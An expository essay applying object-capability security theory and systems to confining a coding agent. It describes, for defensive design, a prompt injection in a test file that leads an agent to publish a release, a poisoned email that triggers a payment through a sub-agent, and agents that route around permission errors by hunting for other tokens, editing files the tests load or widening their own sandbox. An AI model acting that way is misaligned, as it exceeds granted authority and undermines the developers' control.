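$$X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \{\,y : \text{some } x \in X_k \text{ holds a reference to } y\,\}.$$

The calculation stops when a step adds nothing. The table compares an agent that has a shell running as the developer with an agent that has three references: an editor for `src/`, a test runner and a reporter that shows text to the developer.

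| Step | Added with a shell | Added with three references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the shell | the editor, the test runner, the reporter |
| 2 | `src/`, the tests, `deploy/`, the deployment token, git with its saved login, the network | `src/`, read-only views of `src/` and the tests, a scratch directory, the developer's message window |
| 3 | the team's shared repository, the production servers | nothing |

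If the agent has the shell, it can reach both the token and the network in two steps, and together these let it publish a new version of the shop. $R$, the set of effects the agent can cause, therefore overlaps with $H$, the set of harmful effects. If the agent instead has the three references, it can still repair `src/cart.py`, run the tests and report the result, so $R$ contains $N$, the set of effects the task needs. The agent then has no route to `deploy/`, the token or production.

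This calculation follows only arrows that lead away from the agent, but others lead towards it. The harness holds a reference to the agent, and it also holds or can obtain everything the developer has. If the harness might pass any of that to the agent, the whole shop is one connected group and the bound is useless. The right-hand column therefore relies on the harness sending the agent only text after it hands over the three references.

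Miller gives names to these different bounds. Let $EA$ be the authority that a program will eventually have, $TA$ the bound from the arrangement of references alone, and $BA$ the bound that also takes into account how some trusted objects behave. Then

$$EA \subseteq BA \subseteq TA.$$

$EA$ is intractable to compute because it depends on everything the programs will do, and here one of the programs is a language model. $TA$ is easy to compute, but using it often means rejecting safe arrangements. $BA$ is usually the useful one. Any effect outside $BA$ is also outside $EA$, so one can rule it out without predicting what the model will do.

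Limiting permission alone doesn't give this assurance, because it leaves out what a program can do through others. Miller defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions for a small object-oriented language.

### What the calculation assumes

The bound for the agent with three references holds under three conditions:

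- References are unforgeable. The language C++ fails this condition because a program can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer. A language model produces only text, so here the harness must treat a tool name in the model's output as an index into that agent's own list of references. If the name isn't on the list, the call does nothing.
- There is no ambient authority. Every effect outside an object has to go through a reference it holds.
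- The objects that the agent can call behave correctly. If the editor accepts a path that leads out of `src/` and into `deploy/`, the agent has authority over `deploy/` whatever the graph looks like.

None of the conditions requires the model to behave well. The third covers a few small programs, which people can review and test in a way they can't with a model.

The second condition is the hardest to meet in the shop, because the test runner executes code that the agent wrote. Miller's solution is a loader, which takes code and a list of references and creates an object that holds only those references. Here the agent supplies the code and the harness supplies the list. Miller compares this to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer one doesn't trust. The buyer can type in private figures without worry because the calculator has no wires that could carry them back to the manufacturer.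 By the same reasoning, the loaded program is confined, meaning that it can affect or inform the outside only through channels it was given.

Many loaders lack this property because they accept what Miller calls magic names, names that give code authority not on its list. This keeps Java from being an object-capability language, since some of its system classes carry authority and the programmer who loads the code can't withhold them. Miller puts Unix system calls in the same category. Since pytest can make those calls, running it under the developer's account turns the right-hand column of the table into the left-hand one. The three tools would look just as restrictive to the agent and to anyone reading the configuration. To contain the agent, the operating system or the language runtime must prevent the test process from opening files by name.

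The model has two other limits. Miller considers only overt channels, so the bound doesn't cover signals that a program could send by, for example, varying how long it runs. The bound also doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the authority it was granted. An agent with an editor for all of `src/` could still use the CircumEval workaround of changing other files that the tests load, but an agent with an editor for only `src/cart.py` couldn't change any other source file.

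### The read-only wrapper

References in this model give full and permanent access to their target. A developer who wants to grant less puts another object in between. Suppose the agent needs to read the deployment scripts to understand a test, but must not change them:

1. The harness, which holds a reference to `deploy/`, creates a wrapper and endows it with that reference.
2. The wrapper's code forwards requests to read a file or list the directory, and answers every other message with an error.
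3. The harness gives the agent a reference to the wrapper and none to `deploy/`.
4. The agent asks the wrapper for a file and gets its text. If it asks the wrapper to write, it gets an error, and it has no second path to the directory.

This is attenuation, and it requires no change to the underlying system. If a directory wrapper returned a live, writable reference when the agent opened a file, the agent could write to that file directly. The wrapper therefore has to return plain text or wrap each file as well.

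The wrapper's read-only rule blocks writes to this directory whether the agent tries a move, a copy or a script, because all of them need a reference that accepts writes.

### The caretaker

Access that the developer can withdraw later needs a slightly different object. Miller calls it a caretaker and traces it to a 1974 design by David Redell. Suppose the agent may edit `src/` only until the developer starts a review:

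1. The harness creates a switch that is on, a forwarder, and a gate. The forwarder and the gate both hold a reference to the switch, and the forwarder also holds one to the editor.
2. The agent receives the forwarder. The harness keeps the gate.
3. While the switch is on, the forwarder passes every message to the editor and returns the answer, so the agent can use it just as it would use the editor.
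4. When the review starts, the harness uses the gate to turn the switch off. From then on the forwarder returns only errors.

If the agent has passed the forwarder to a sub-agent, the sub-agent loses access at the same moment, so nobody needs to find out who received copies.

Several published papers had claimed that capability systems cannot revoke access. Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can take a capability back from a program that holds it, but access can still be revoked if the program holds only a forwarder that can be switched off. After the review starts, the agent still holds the forwarder and may send it messages, but the forwarder no longer passes them on. The agent has therefore lost the authority to edit `src/`, which it had only through the forwarder and never as a permission of its own.

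The same gap causes trouble for audits. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised resource. An agent that used the resource through a caretaker wouldn't be on the list, even though the agent could have caused the damage. Miller points out that this can happen without malice or accident, when programs carefully limit the access they hand out. An audit of a coding agent would have to include what the forwarding objects do.

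### The membrane

A caretaker controls one reference and passes on whatever the target returns. If the editor responded to "open `cart.py`" with a direct reference to the file, the agent could keep using that reference after the harness turned the switch off. Miller's caretaker is therefore safe only if its owner can rely on the target not to hand out such references.

A membrane removes this weakness by treating everything that crosses it in the same way:

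1. It starts as a caretaker around one object, with a single switch.
2. When an answer contains a reference, the membrane puts a new caretaker around that reference before passing it to the agent.
3. When the agent includes a reference in a message, the membrane wraps it too, so that the target can't reach the agent's side directly either.
4. Every new caretaker applies the same rule to its own messages and shares the original switch. Turning it off cuts all the connections at once.

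The two sides stay separated even if both try to stay connected, as long as they have no other link. Miller notes that the simple version is too inefficient for practical use because the number of wrappers grows with the traffic.

Plain data passes through a membrane unwrapped, because revoking access to a number or text would achieve nothing once the other side has seen it. This exception is serious for a coding agent, because an agent that has read a token through the membrane still has it after the membrane is revoked, and only the server that accepts the token can invalidate it.

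Any program can build these three objects from references it already holds. An agent that hands part of its task to a sub-agent could put a caretaker around its own forwarder without knowing that the harness had already used one. The sub-agent would lose access when either switch was turned off. If the agent's caretaker has a bug, the sub-agent may keep access longer than the agent intended, but the harness can still cut off both agents.

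### Can a program check any permission system for leaks?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no tool can determine, for every permission system, whether the agent could ever gain a given right.

Harrison and colleagues describe a permission system as an access matrix plus a finite set of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and then performs a list of primitive operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a row or column. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give any other program the right to read it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right $r$ if some sequence of commands enters $r$ into a cell that did not contain it before. Most useful systems are trivially unsafe in this sense, because owners can share their files. They therefore suggest deleting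 the trusted programs from the matrix before checking whether it is safe, which in the shop means leaving out the harness.

The proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each tape cell becomes a program in the matrix, and each program "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the program has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which sits with the program for the cell that the machine is reading.
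- Each possible move of the machine becomes a command. When the machine moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new program.

The right that stands for the machine's final state then leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. Alan Turing's work showed that no algorithm can decide whether every machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every permission system. Even for at least one fixed system, no algorithm can decide safety from every starting matrix.

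The result rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular system. Harrison and colleagues say it should not discourage people who verify operating systems. They also prove that safety is decidable if each command performs only one primitive operation, though they concede that such systems are unrealistic, since a command could not both create a file and record its owner. They classify the problem for these systems as NP-complete, which probably means exponential time in the worst case. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected a faulty assumption in part of that proof. Safety is also decidable if commands cannot create new rows or columns, but the problem is then complete for polynomial space, so a general checker would probably be too slow for large systems.

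The practical lesson for anyone designing an agent's permissions is to keep the rules for changing them simple. Miller says it is "depressingly easy" to design rules whose safety is undecidable, but notes that researchers have proved safety decidable for at least three protection systems.

### The take-grant model

The best-known contrast is the take-grant model, which fixes the rules for passing rights in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave an early fast test for it. Bishop (1988), in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents the system as a graph of active subjects and passive objects, with rights as labels on the arrows. There are four rules:

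- Take: if $x$ has the take right over $y$, then $x$ can acquire any right that $y$ has over $z$.
- Grant: if $x$ has the grant right over $y$, then $x$ can give $y$ any right that $x$ has over $z$.
- Create: a subject can create a new vertex and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights it has.

If $x$ lacks a certain right over $y$, it can obtain that right only if some vertex $s$ has it and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects $x$ with $s$. Subjects that such arrows join directly form an "island", in which every subject can obtain any right that another has. The test for whether $x$ can obtain the right is to look for a series of islands, linked by paths of certain permitted shapes, between $x$ and $s$. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new vertices.

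When two subjects cooperate, a take or grant right between them lets rights pass in both directions, whichever of them holds it. Suppose agent $A$ has the take right over agent $B$, and $B$ wants a right that $A$ has over a file. $B$ creates an empty mailbox with take and grant rights over it. $A$ takes the grant right over the mailbox from $B$ and uses it to give the mailbox $A$'s right over the file. $B$ then takes that right from the mailbox. A developer who meant $A$ to supervise $B$ has in effect pooled the two agents' permissions.

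The fast test applies only to systems that follow these four rules, and it assumes that every subject cooperates in spreading the right. A finding that the right cannot spread is therefore reliable within the model, but a finding that it can spread may depend on a trusted program doing something it would never do. For example, a caretaker can look like a leak. Bishop also distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which requires an implementation that follows the model. Proofs about real kernels are attempts to show that the implementation does so.

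Bishop adds separate rules for the flow of information, which also needs checking alongside the transfer of rights. If one subject can write to a file that another can read, information can flow from the first to the second without either gaining a right. In the shop, the agent writes `src/cart.py`, and the developer's deployment script later reads it and puts the code online. The agent never obtains a reference to production, but its code may run there. That flow is the purpose of the task, so no arrangement of references can block it without also blocking the repair.

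### Boebert's objection

In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that an "unmodified capability machine", meaning one that controls access to stored data only through capabilities, could not enforce the \*-property (pronounced "star property"). This basic military rule allows a program to write only to storage at its own security level or higher, so that secrets can't flow down. A companion rule allows a program to read only at its own level or lower.

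Miller and colleagues reconstruct the attack with two programs and two storage areas. Alice and the area Low are at the lower level, while Bob and the area High are at the upper level. Alice may read and write Low and may write to High. Bob may read and write High and may read Low. Every one of these permissions complies with the two rules. Then:

1. Alice takes her capability to write to Low and stores it in Low.
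2. Bob reads Low, as he may, and obtains that capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and writes it to Low, where Alice can read it.

For many years, researchers cited this as evidence that capability systems could not confine programs at all. Miller and colleagues replied that step 1 works only if an area for data can also hold capabilities. In most capability systems, the kernel or the language runtime separates data from capabilities, so reading one is a different operation from reading the other and requires a different permission. The designer can then let only data cross between the levels. Alice cannot put her capability where Bob can read it, so the attack fails at step 1.

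Miller builds the one-way channel from ordinary objects. A "data diode" has a variable that can hold only a whole number, an object that writes it and another that reads it. Alice's side gets the writer and Bob's side gets the reader, so numbers can pass up from Alice to Bob but nothing can pass back down, and capabilities can't pass in either direction. An analysis of the references alone would still support Boebert's argument, because all these objects are connected. The guarantee comes from the diode's behaviour, so here again $BA$ is much tighter than $TA$.

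On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter complained that Miller and colleagues meet such objections by extending the capability model. The complaint has some merit, because the machine that Boebert described didn't separate capabilities from data, and the repair adds that separation. But the separation was already common in capability systems, and the repaired system still satisfies Boebert's definition because capabilities remain its only control on access. Miller and Shapiro report that Boebert later described the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

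### Rows, keys and object capabilities

Miller and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different meanings of "capability". Some authors use the word for a row of the access matrix, others for something like a physical key that its holder can copy, and others for an object reference.

| | Rows of the matrix | Keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a program select the authority it uses? | no | yes | yes |
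| Must Alice have access to Bob to pass him a right? | unspecified | no | yes |
| Can a program stand in for a resource? | unspecified | no | yes |

A row of an access matrix records which rights a program has at one moment, but not how those rights may move. Two systems with identical rows can therefore differ greatly in which rights an agent could have a minute later. If capabilities work like keys, anyone can give a copy to anyone else, so confinement is impossible. Revocation is also impossible, because nobody can put a forwarder between a key and its lock. Object-capability systems make confinement possible by requiring a program to hold a reference to the recipient before it can pass on a capability. They make revocation possible by letting another program, such as a caretaker, stand in for the resource.

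Boebert's conclusion does hold for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, because any channel that carries data will also carry capabilities. Miller and colleagues give the distributed operating system Amoeba as an example, though designers have found ways to avoid the problem in some systems of this type. Miller finds the same limit between computers that don't trust each other, because a network carries only bits. If one machine sends another all its secret keys, the second can impersonate the first completely.

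The deployment token in the shop example is a capability of this kind. Because the token is text, once it appears in a file or command output that the agent reads, the agent can copy it into source code, a report or a message to another agent, and none of the rules about passing references apply. Signed tokens with built-in limits can reduce what someone could do with such a copy. To keep the token inside the reference graph, the developer would have to put it in a separate publishing object that uses the token but never returns it, and give the agent a reference to that object only when a task involves publishing.

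## Capability operating systems and runtimes in practice

The shop's test runner needs a loader that gives code only the references on a list. Such loaders have existed since the 1980s, including in the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS, and newer runtimes offer something similar for code that an agent writes. Most computers still kept access-control lists, partly for reasons that matter less now.

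### KeyKOS: inspecting a program's keys instead of its code

Tymshare, a company that sold computer time to businesses, began work on KeyKOS in 1975 because its customers shared machines without trusting each other. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues) reports that KeyKOS entered production in January 1983 and that several mainframes ran it for over three years without losing running programs, even when the power failed.

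KeyKOS calls its capabilities "keys." It stores data in pages and keys in nodes, and only the kernel can read the bits of a key. A program refers to a key by the number of the slot that holds it, so the program cannot forge a key.

New programs come from factories. A factory holds a program's code along with any keys the program needs, and it builds copies on request. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues (1986), in *Security in KeyKOS*, describe a customer who wants to run a stranger's algorithm on private data:

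1. The stranger puts the algorithm into a factory and gives the customer a key to the factory.
2. The customer has a factory of their own inspect the stranger's factory for "holes", which are keys that would let the finished program act on something outside.
3. If there are no holes beyond those the customer accepts, the customer orders a copy, supplies the storage for it, and only then hands over the data.

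Some keys are harmless, such as one to a library that the program only reads. Ordinary read access doesn't guarantee this, because a program might read a node and find a key in it that permits writing. KeyKOS therefore has a "sense key", which weakens every key fetched through it to read-only, at any depth.

The inspection covers only the keys that code will hold, not its algorithm. This makes it useful for code that an agent writes, such as a test suite, because the inspector doesn't need to know what the code will do.

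### EROS: a proof of confinement

Jonathan Shapiro began EROS in 1991 as a reconstruction of KeyKOS, after the company that owned KeyKOS failed. EROS stayed a research system, and development ended in 2005. Its version of the factory is the constructor (Shapiro 2005, *The EROS Constructor*). A developer installs a program's capabilities in a constructor and then seals it, after which nobody can add more. Before creating a copy of the program, a user can have the constructor check in constant time whether the copy would have any capability to the outside world apart from those the user provides.

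The answer is reliable only if the constructor is genuine. A system service called the metaconstructor can confirm this, and each user's account comes with a capability to that service. An attacker could defeat the check by substituting fakes for both the metaconstructor and the constructor.

In 2000, Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof that the mechanism enforces confinement in a formal model of EROS. Shapiro wrote in a mailing-list reply that the team had also used model checking to compare the real code with the model, and that bugs were still possible. Few programs ran the check themselves, but the shell ran it constantly, and that was generally enough because confinement extends to everything a confined program starts.

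The guarantee is stronger for capabilities than for data. A program can leak a secret by varying how long its work takes, and Shapiro conceded in an exchange quoted by Brunswick (2005) that there is no general remedy. Capabilities can't be leaked this way, because the receiver has no operation that turns a signal into a capability. Shapiro noted that capabilities that are plain data lack this protection, and the shop's deployment token is one of them.

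In 2006, participants on the same mailing lists debated whether a program that starts other programs needs all of their authority, a question that also applies to coding agents. Marcus Brinkmann argued that the text editor Emacs would need it, because users can start other programs from its shell. Shapiro replied that in EROS the user can give Emacs a directory of constructors. Each constructor starts a program and contains the authority that program needs, even if Emacs lacks it. In the same way, an agent that cannot read licensed libraries could start a compiler that reads them.

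### seL4: what the proofs cover

seL4 is a small capability-based kernel with machine-checked proofs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved in 2013 that its 8,830 lines of C enforce limits on information flow. According to seL4's own account, the proofs for the supported configurations show that:

- the C code does what the specification says and nothing more, and the compiled program matches the C code;
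- an application can't modify data without authorisation (integrity);
- an application can't learn another's information without authorisation (confidentiality);
- an application can't interfere with another's access to resources (availability).

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* also proves a result called authority confinement, an upper bound on how authority can change as programs run. This bound resembles $TA$ from the previous section, but it comes with a proof that the actual kernel stays within it.

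*What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which seL4's proofs depend. The hardware must be correct, as must about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or work correctly. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels. The system must also be set up properly, since the proofs don't protect `deploy/` if someone gives the agent's component write access to it.

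The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, though there have been some in unverified configurations. The unverified configurations include multicore operation and Intel's virtualisation extensions. Coding agents use tools built for Linux-like systems, and the obvious way to run Linux on seL4 is in a virtual machine. On an ordinary multicore PC, that would rely on both of these unverified features.

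The approach works outside the laboratory. In a US defence research programme, Boeing engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software around seL4. A team of professional attackers started with control of a Linux virtual machine on board and could not break out of it.

### Capsicum: capabilities inside Unix

Capsicum takes a less radical approach, adding capabilities to Unix so developers can convert one program at a time. Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented it in *Capsicum* (2010), and FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has included it since version 9.

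A program starts normally, opens what it needs, and then makes the `cap_enter` system call. This puts it irreversibly in capability mode, which every process it starts afterwards inherits. A process in this mode can't use global names, which are names any process on the machine can try, such as file paths, network addresses and process IDs. It keeps its open file descriptors, and other processes can send it more.

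Ordinary file descriptors are slightly too powerful to serve as capabilities. For example, a program with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permission settings. Capsicum therefore attaches to each descriptor a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A program can make a new capability from an old one only if the new list is a subset of the old.

A descriptor can also refer to a directory. Suppose the agent's editor holds one for `src/`. It can open `cart.py` relative to that descriptor, but the kernel refuses absolute paths and any path containing `..`, so the editor cannot name `deploy/`. Watson and colleagues banned `..` entirely because two cooperating processes could otherwise rearrange directories during a lookup and escape.

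The checks are deep in the kernel, in the function that handles every path lookup and the one that converts every descriptor into a usable reference, so the same check applies whichever program or system call makes the request. This is the main difference from a harness that checks each tool separately.

The amount of work needed to convert a program varied enormously:

| Program | Lines changed | What the change involved |
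|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 2, or about 10 with tighter limits | entering capability mode before reading any traffic |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | 2 | strengthening a separation that already existed |
| gzip, which compresses files | 409 (about 16% of its source) | moving compression into a separate process |
| Chromium, a web browser | about 100 | restricting the processes that display web pages |

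The small numbers depend on the programs' existing design. tcpdump opens everything at the start and then runs a loop, and Chromium was already split into processes. By comparison, Chromium's Windows sandbox, based on access-control lists, took 22,350 lines and left network connections unprotected. A policy for SELinux, a Linux access-control system, took only 200 lines but let the sandboxed processes read every file in the system's configuration directory.

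Even the easy conversions introduced bugs. After the two-line change, tcpdump couldn't look up domain names, because a library didn't open its configuration file until the first lookup. gzip at first seemed faster, but only because the new process never received the compression setting. After the developers fixed this, the sandbox added about 2.4 milliseconds per run.

The shop's pytest would be harder to sandbox than tcpdump. It imports modules by path throughout its run, and the tests may open files or start other programs at any point. Calling `cap_enter` at the start would break most of this. A harness would have to supply directory descriptors for the project and its libraries, plus a version of Python that uses them.

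### The powerbox: choosing a file grants access to it

If a program starts with no access to files, someone has to grant access whenever the user wants to open one. A powerbox does this through the familiar "Open" dialog:

1. The program asks the powerbox for a file.
2. The powerbox, a trusted component with the user's full authority, displays the files. The program can't see this list.
3. The user chooses one, and the powerbox gives the program a capability to that file alone.

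When a user chooses a file to open, as they would anyway, that choice can also give the program access to the file. CapDesk, a desktop that Miller presents as virus-safe, was built this way in the capability language E. Polaris, from HP Labs, applied the same idea to unmodified Windows XP programs. It ran each program in a restricted account, copied in the file the user had chosen, and copied any changes back to the original.

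For a coding agent, the harness could act as the powerbox. The developer picks `src/cart.py` from a menu while writing the request, and the harness gives the agent an editor for that file. If the agent finds that the bug is in `src/tax.py`, it asks for another file and the developer sees a picker. The developer chooses the resource in the picker, whereas an ordinary permission prompt asks them to approve or reject a command the agent wrote. Clicking "yes" out of habit therefore can't grant access to `deploy/`.

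A file picker wouldn't work for every file, because an agent may read hundreds during a task and nobody wants to select them one at a time. A sensible compromise would be to grant read access to `src/` at the start and use the picker for writes elsewhere. A persuasive agent could still talk the developer into choosing the wrong file. If the agent runs overnight with nobody there to choose, it would have to record the request and either stop or continue with something else.

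Commands need a similar arrangement. Plash, an experimental shell that Watson and colleagues discuss, runs with the user's authority but sandboxes each command with access only to the files that the command line refers to. It works well for simple pipelines and needs almost no changes to programs. If the agent writes the command line, though, it also chooses the files, so the harness must limit which files the shell can hand over.

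### Runtimes for code that an agent writes

Agents often write short programs to process data or combine tool calls. These programs are new, so compatibility matters less. Several runtimes can start them with no ambient authority.

**WASI** is a standard set of system interfaces for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can affect anything outside itself only by calling functions that its host supplies. With WASI, the host can open a directory in advance and restrict the program to paths inside it. WASI drew on CloudABI, a system based on Capsicum. CloudABI's developers abandoned it in 2020 for lack of interest and pointed users to WASI. Python runs on WASI, so a harness could run some tests that way. But Python programs can't start other programs under WASI, which rules out many test suites and most build tools.

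**Hardened JavaScript** turns JavaScript into an object-capability language. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, then runs each piece of code in a compartment with its own set of global names. Code in a compartment can't use the network unless someone has put a network function there.

Endo, a project built on Hardened JavaScript, also works with existing packages. Most JavaScript libraries get powerful capabilities from global objects, so a companion tool called LavaMoat works out which ones each package appears to need, writes a policy that people can review, and enforces it through Endo. This stops a package from gaining network access in an update. It helps less if the package was already using the network maliciously when LavaMoat wrote the policy, unless the reviewer notices.

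The project's Familiar demonstration applies the same ideas to an AI agent, which can use only the capabilities that someone gives it. This working prototype shows that such an environment is possible, but not how well agents perform ordinary software work in one.

**Cloudflare's bindings** are a commercial version of the idea. A program on the company's Workers platform receives a binding, an object for each resource it may use, such as a database or a storage bucket. In September 2025, Cloudflare described a way to run agent-written code on this platform. The model writes a program that calls its tools, and the harness runs it in a fresh sandbox with general network access turned off. The program can reach the tools only through bindings, and the credentials stay on the other side, so it can use a service without having the key. The shop could keep its deployment token behind a binding.

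These runtimes are better suited to the code that connects an agent's tools than to the project the agent is working on. If the agent also has a shell on the developer's machine, confining a JavaScript program perfectly does little to contain the agent.

### Why access-control lists won

Traditional Unix had to protect the users of a shared machine from each other, and access-control lists based on user accounts did that reasonably well. Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, argues that today's users need finer control, such as sharing one contact or one calendar. By the time the main danger was a program running in the user's own account, a vast amount of software assumed it could open any file the user could.

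Compatibility with that software was probably the biggest obstacle for pure capability systems. Even on KeyKOS, according to Rajunas and colleagues, most software development took place in CMS, a conventional IBM environment running on top of it. Capsicum avoids the problem by making conversion optional. *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) presents gradual migration as an advantage over rewriting programs for a full capability system. But unconverted programs run as before. The Linux version of Capsicum never became part of the main kernel.

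Administrators also had reasons to prefer access-control lists. They can change who may use a directory by editing one entry, and an auditor can read the same list to see immediately who has access, although it leaves out indirect authority. Capabilities are spread across running programs, and in 1986 KeyKOS had only a prototype of the database that would record who held what. In Capsicum, the policy is part of each program's code, so the two can't contradict each other, but Watson and colleagues concede that this leaves no separate policy to analyse.

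Finally, someone has to split programs into communicating processes. Watson and colleagues call programmability the "single largest problem" with Capsicum and similar approaches, because programs divided this way are harder to write, debug and maintain. Speed was an objection to many earlier systems built from small communicating parts, but it is probably not a decisive one for Capsicum, whose checks slowed the measured file operations by about 4 to 10%.

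### What changes when an agent can rewrite the software

The effort of splitting programs has fallen the most. Most of the 409 lines added to gzip packed and unpacked messages between two processes, which is routine work for a current coding agent. An agent can also run a converted program, see which operations the kernel refuses, and trace each refusal to a library that opens a file after the program has entered its sandbox.

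In this last step, an agent whose goal is to make the errors stop can grant every capability the program requests, which gradually restores ambient authority. CircumEval's agents treated permission errors as obstacles in much the same way. People, or at least a separate process with different instructions, should therefore decide which capabilities a program gets, even if an agent writes the code. The agent also shouldn't be able to modify the sandbox it will later run in.

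Administration and auditing also become easier, because a harness that hands out every initial capability can record each grant and its task, then revoke all the grants when the task ends. This is much simpler than tracking capabilities across a whole company for years.

Compatibility remains the hardest problem, because rewriting one program doesn't change the others it depends on:

- Compilers look for headers and libraries at fixed paths and write temporary files to shared directories.
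- Package managers contact the network, keep caches in the home directory, and often run installation scripts written by strangers.
- Git reads settings from the home directory, runs scripts called hooks, and uses saved logins to contact other machines.

An agent could adapt a compiler for one project, but the team would then have to maintain its own version of that compiler. The agent can't realistically adapt every installation script in a package registry, and those scripts change with each release.

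The KeyKOS developers' use of CMS suggests that it is more practical to leave the old tools unchanged and put them all inside one boundary. A harness can start a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project, the compiler and git, but no home directory, saved login or deployment token. The tools have ambient authority over everything inside, as they were designed to, but little there needs protecting. The agent can change the copy of `deploy/` without affecting the shop, if someone checks the changes before they leave the container or virtual machine.

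The boundary then needs only a few capabilities, such as one for fetching packages from an approved registry and one for submitting changes for review. Davidovich and colleagues' results suggest that current agents can work within such limits with a modest drop in completed tasks. But this control is coarse. An installation script inside the container can read or alter any source file there, because nothing separates it from the agent's other tools.

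## The confused deputy and separate authority for each agent

Dividing the authority inside a container requires deciding which program holds which part, and on whose behalf. The standard example of getting this wrong is a compiler from the 1970s. Hardy (1988) tells the "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy*. It took place at Tymshare, the company where KeyKOS began.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

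1. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The company wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the compiler also wrote to a file called STAT in SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
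3. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user found out that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system saw the license and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the license, even though the code itself had not changed.

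Checking the file name would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some had legitimate access to files in SYSX. A list of forbidden names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file.

Checking identity doesn't work either. The table shows which writes succeed under each possible rule:

| Whose rights the system checks | Statistics to STAT | Debugging output to the user's own file | Debugging output to BILL |
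|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler's | yes | no | yes |
| The user's | no | yes | no |
| Either is enough | yes | yes | yes |
| Both must have the right | no | no | no |
| *What Tymshare wanted* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* |

Tymshare's system followed the "either is enough" rule. None of the four rules gives the desired result, because the right answer depends on which of its two jobs the compiler is doing, and a request to open a file doesn't include that information. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating whose authority it was using. This fixed the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system also protected things other than files.

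With capabilities, the compiler receives one for STAT when it is installed, which its statistics code uses. The user supplies another for the output file, which the debugging code uses. A user who has no capability for BILL has nothing to pass to the compiler, so the attack fails before the compiler does anything. The compiler doesn't need file names or make any checks.

### The coding agent as deputy

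*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions. Let $U$ be the party making a request, $D$ the deputy, and $(o, r)$ the right to perform operation $r$ on object $o$. Then:

- $(o,r) \notin \mathrm{Priv}(U)$, so the requester lacks the right;
- $(o,r) \in \mathrm{Priv}(D)$, so the deputy has it;
- $U$ sends $D$ a request;
- $D$ exercises the right as a consequence.

In the shop example, suppose an outside contributor hides an instruction in a test file, and the agent follows it and publishes a new version of the shop. The contributor has no right to publish, but the agent can read the deployment token, so all four conditions hold. Like the compiler, the agent supplies a name as a string, and the system checks that name against authority that came from someone else.

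*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents differ from the classic confused deputy in three ways: their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, authority passes through a chain of people, sub-agents and services, and the malicious request arrives inside a document or tool response rather than as an explicit call. In its worked example, a user asks for a summary of invoices. One of the emails requests a payment, and the orchestrator (the agent that delegates the work) passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service makes the payment because the credential is valid.

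Hardy's solution doesn't carry over directly because the request arrives as text. Tymshare's users could pass a capability along with a request, but the author of a poisoned email can send only text, so any effect must come from authority the agent already has. The compiler's programmers also decided once which capability each line of code would use, whereas a model chooses again at every call, after reading the developer's request and the attacker's text in the same context. The attacker's text can therefore lead the agent to use the wrong capability, even if its capabilities are unforgeable.

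*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. The post recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, a rule taken from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Taken literally, this rule would stop a coding agent from editing anything once it had read a stranger's bug report. Practical designs have one component read the text and a separate one act.

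### A deputy that nobody tricked

Many of the workarounds in earlier sections don't fit the definition of a confused deputy. When an agent gets an authentication error and searches for another access token, the only requester is the developer, who is entitled to use that token. A perfect record of where each instruction came from would trace the search back to the developer's request. Requiring the agent to select whose authority it is using wouldn't help, because it would deliberately select the developer's.

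Capabilities can still help, but only by removing authority. The agent can't use a token it can't reach, so there is no need to distinguish outside requests from the developer's. Someone therefore has to decide what authority the agent should not have, and can rarely do so from the request alone.

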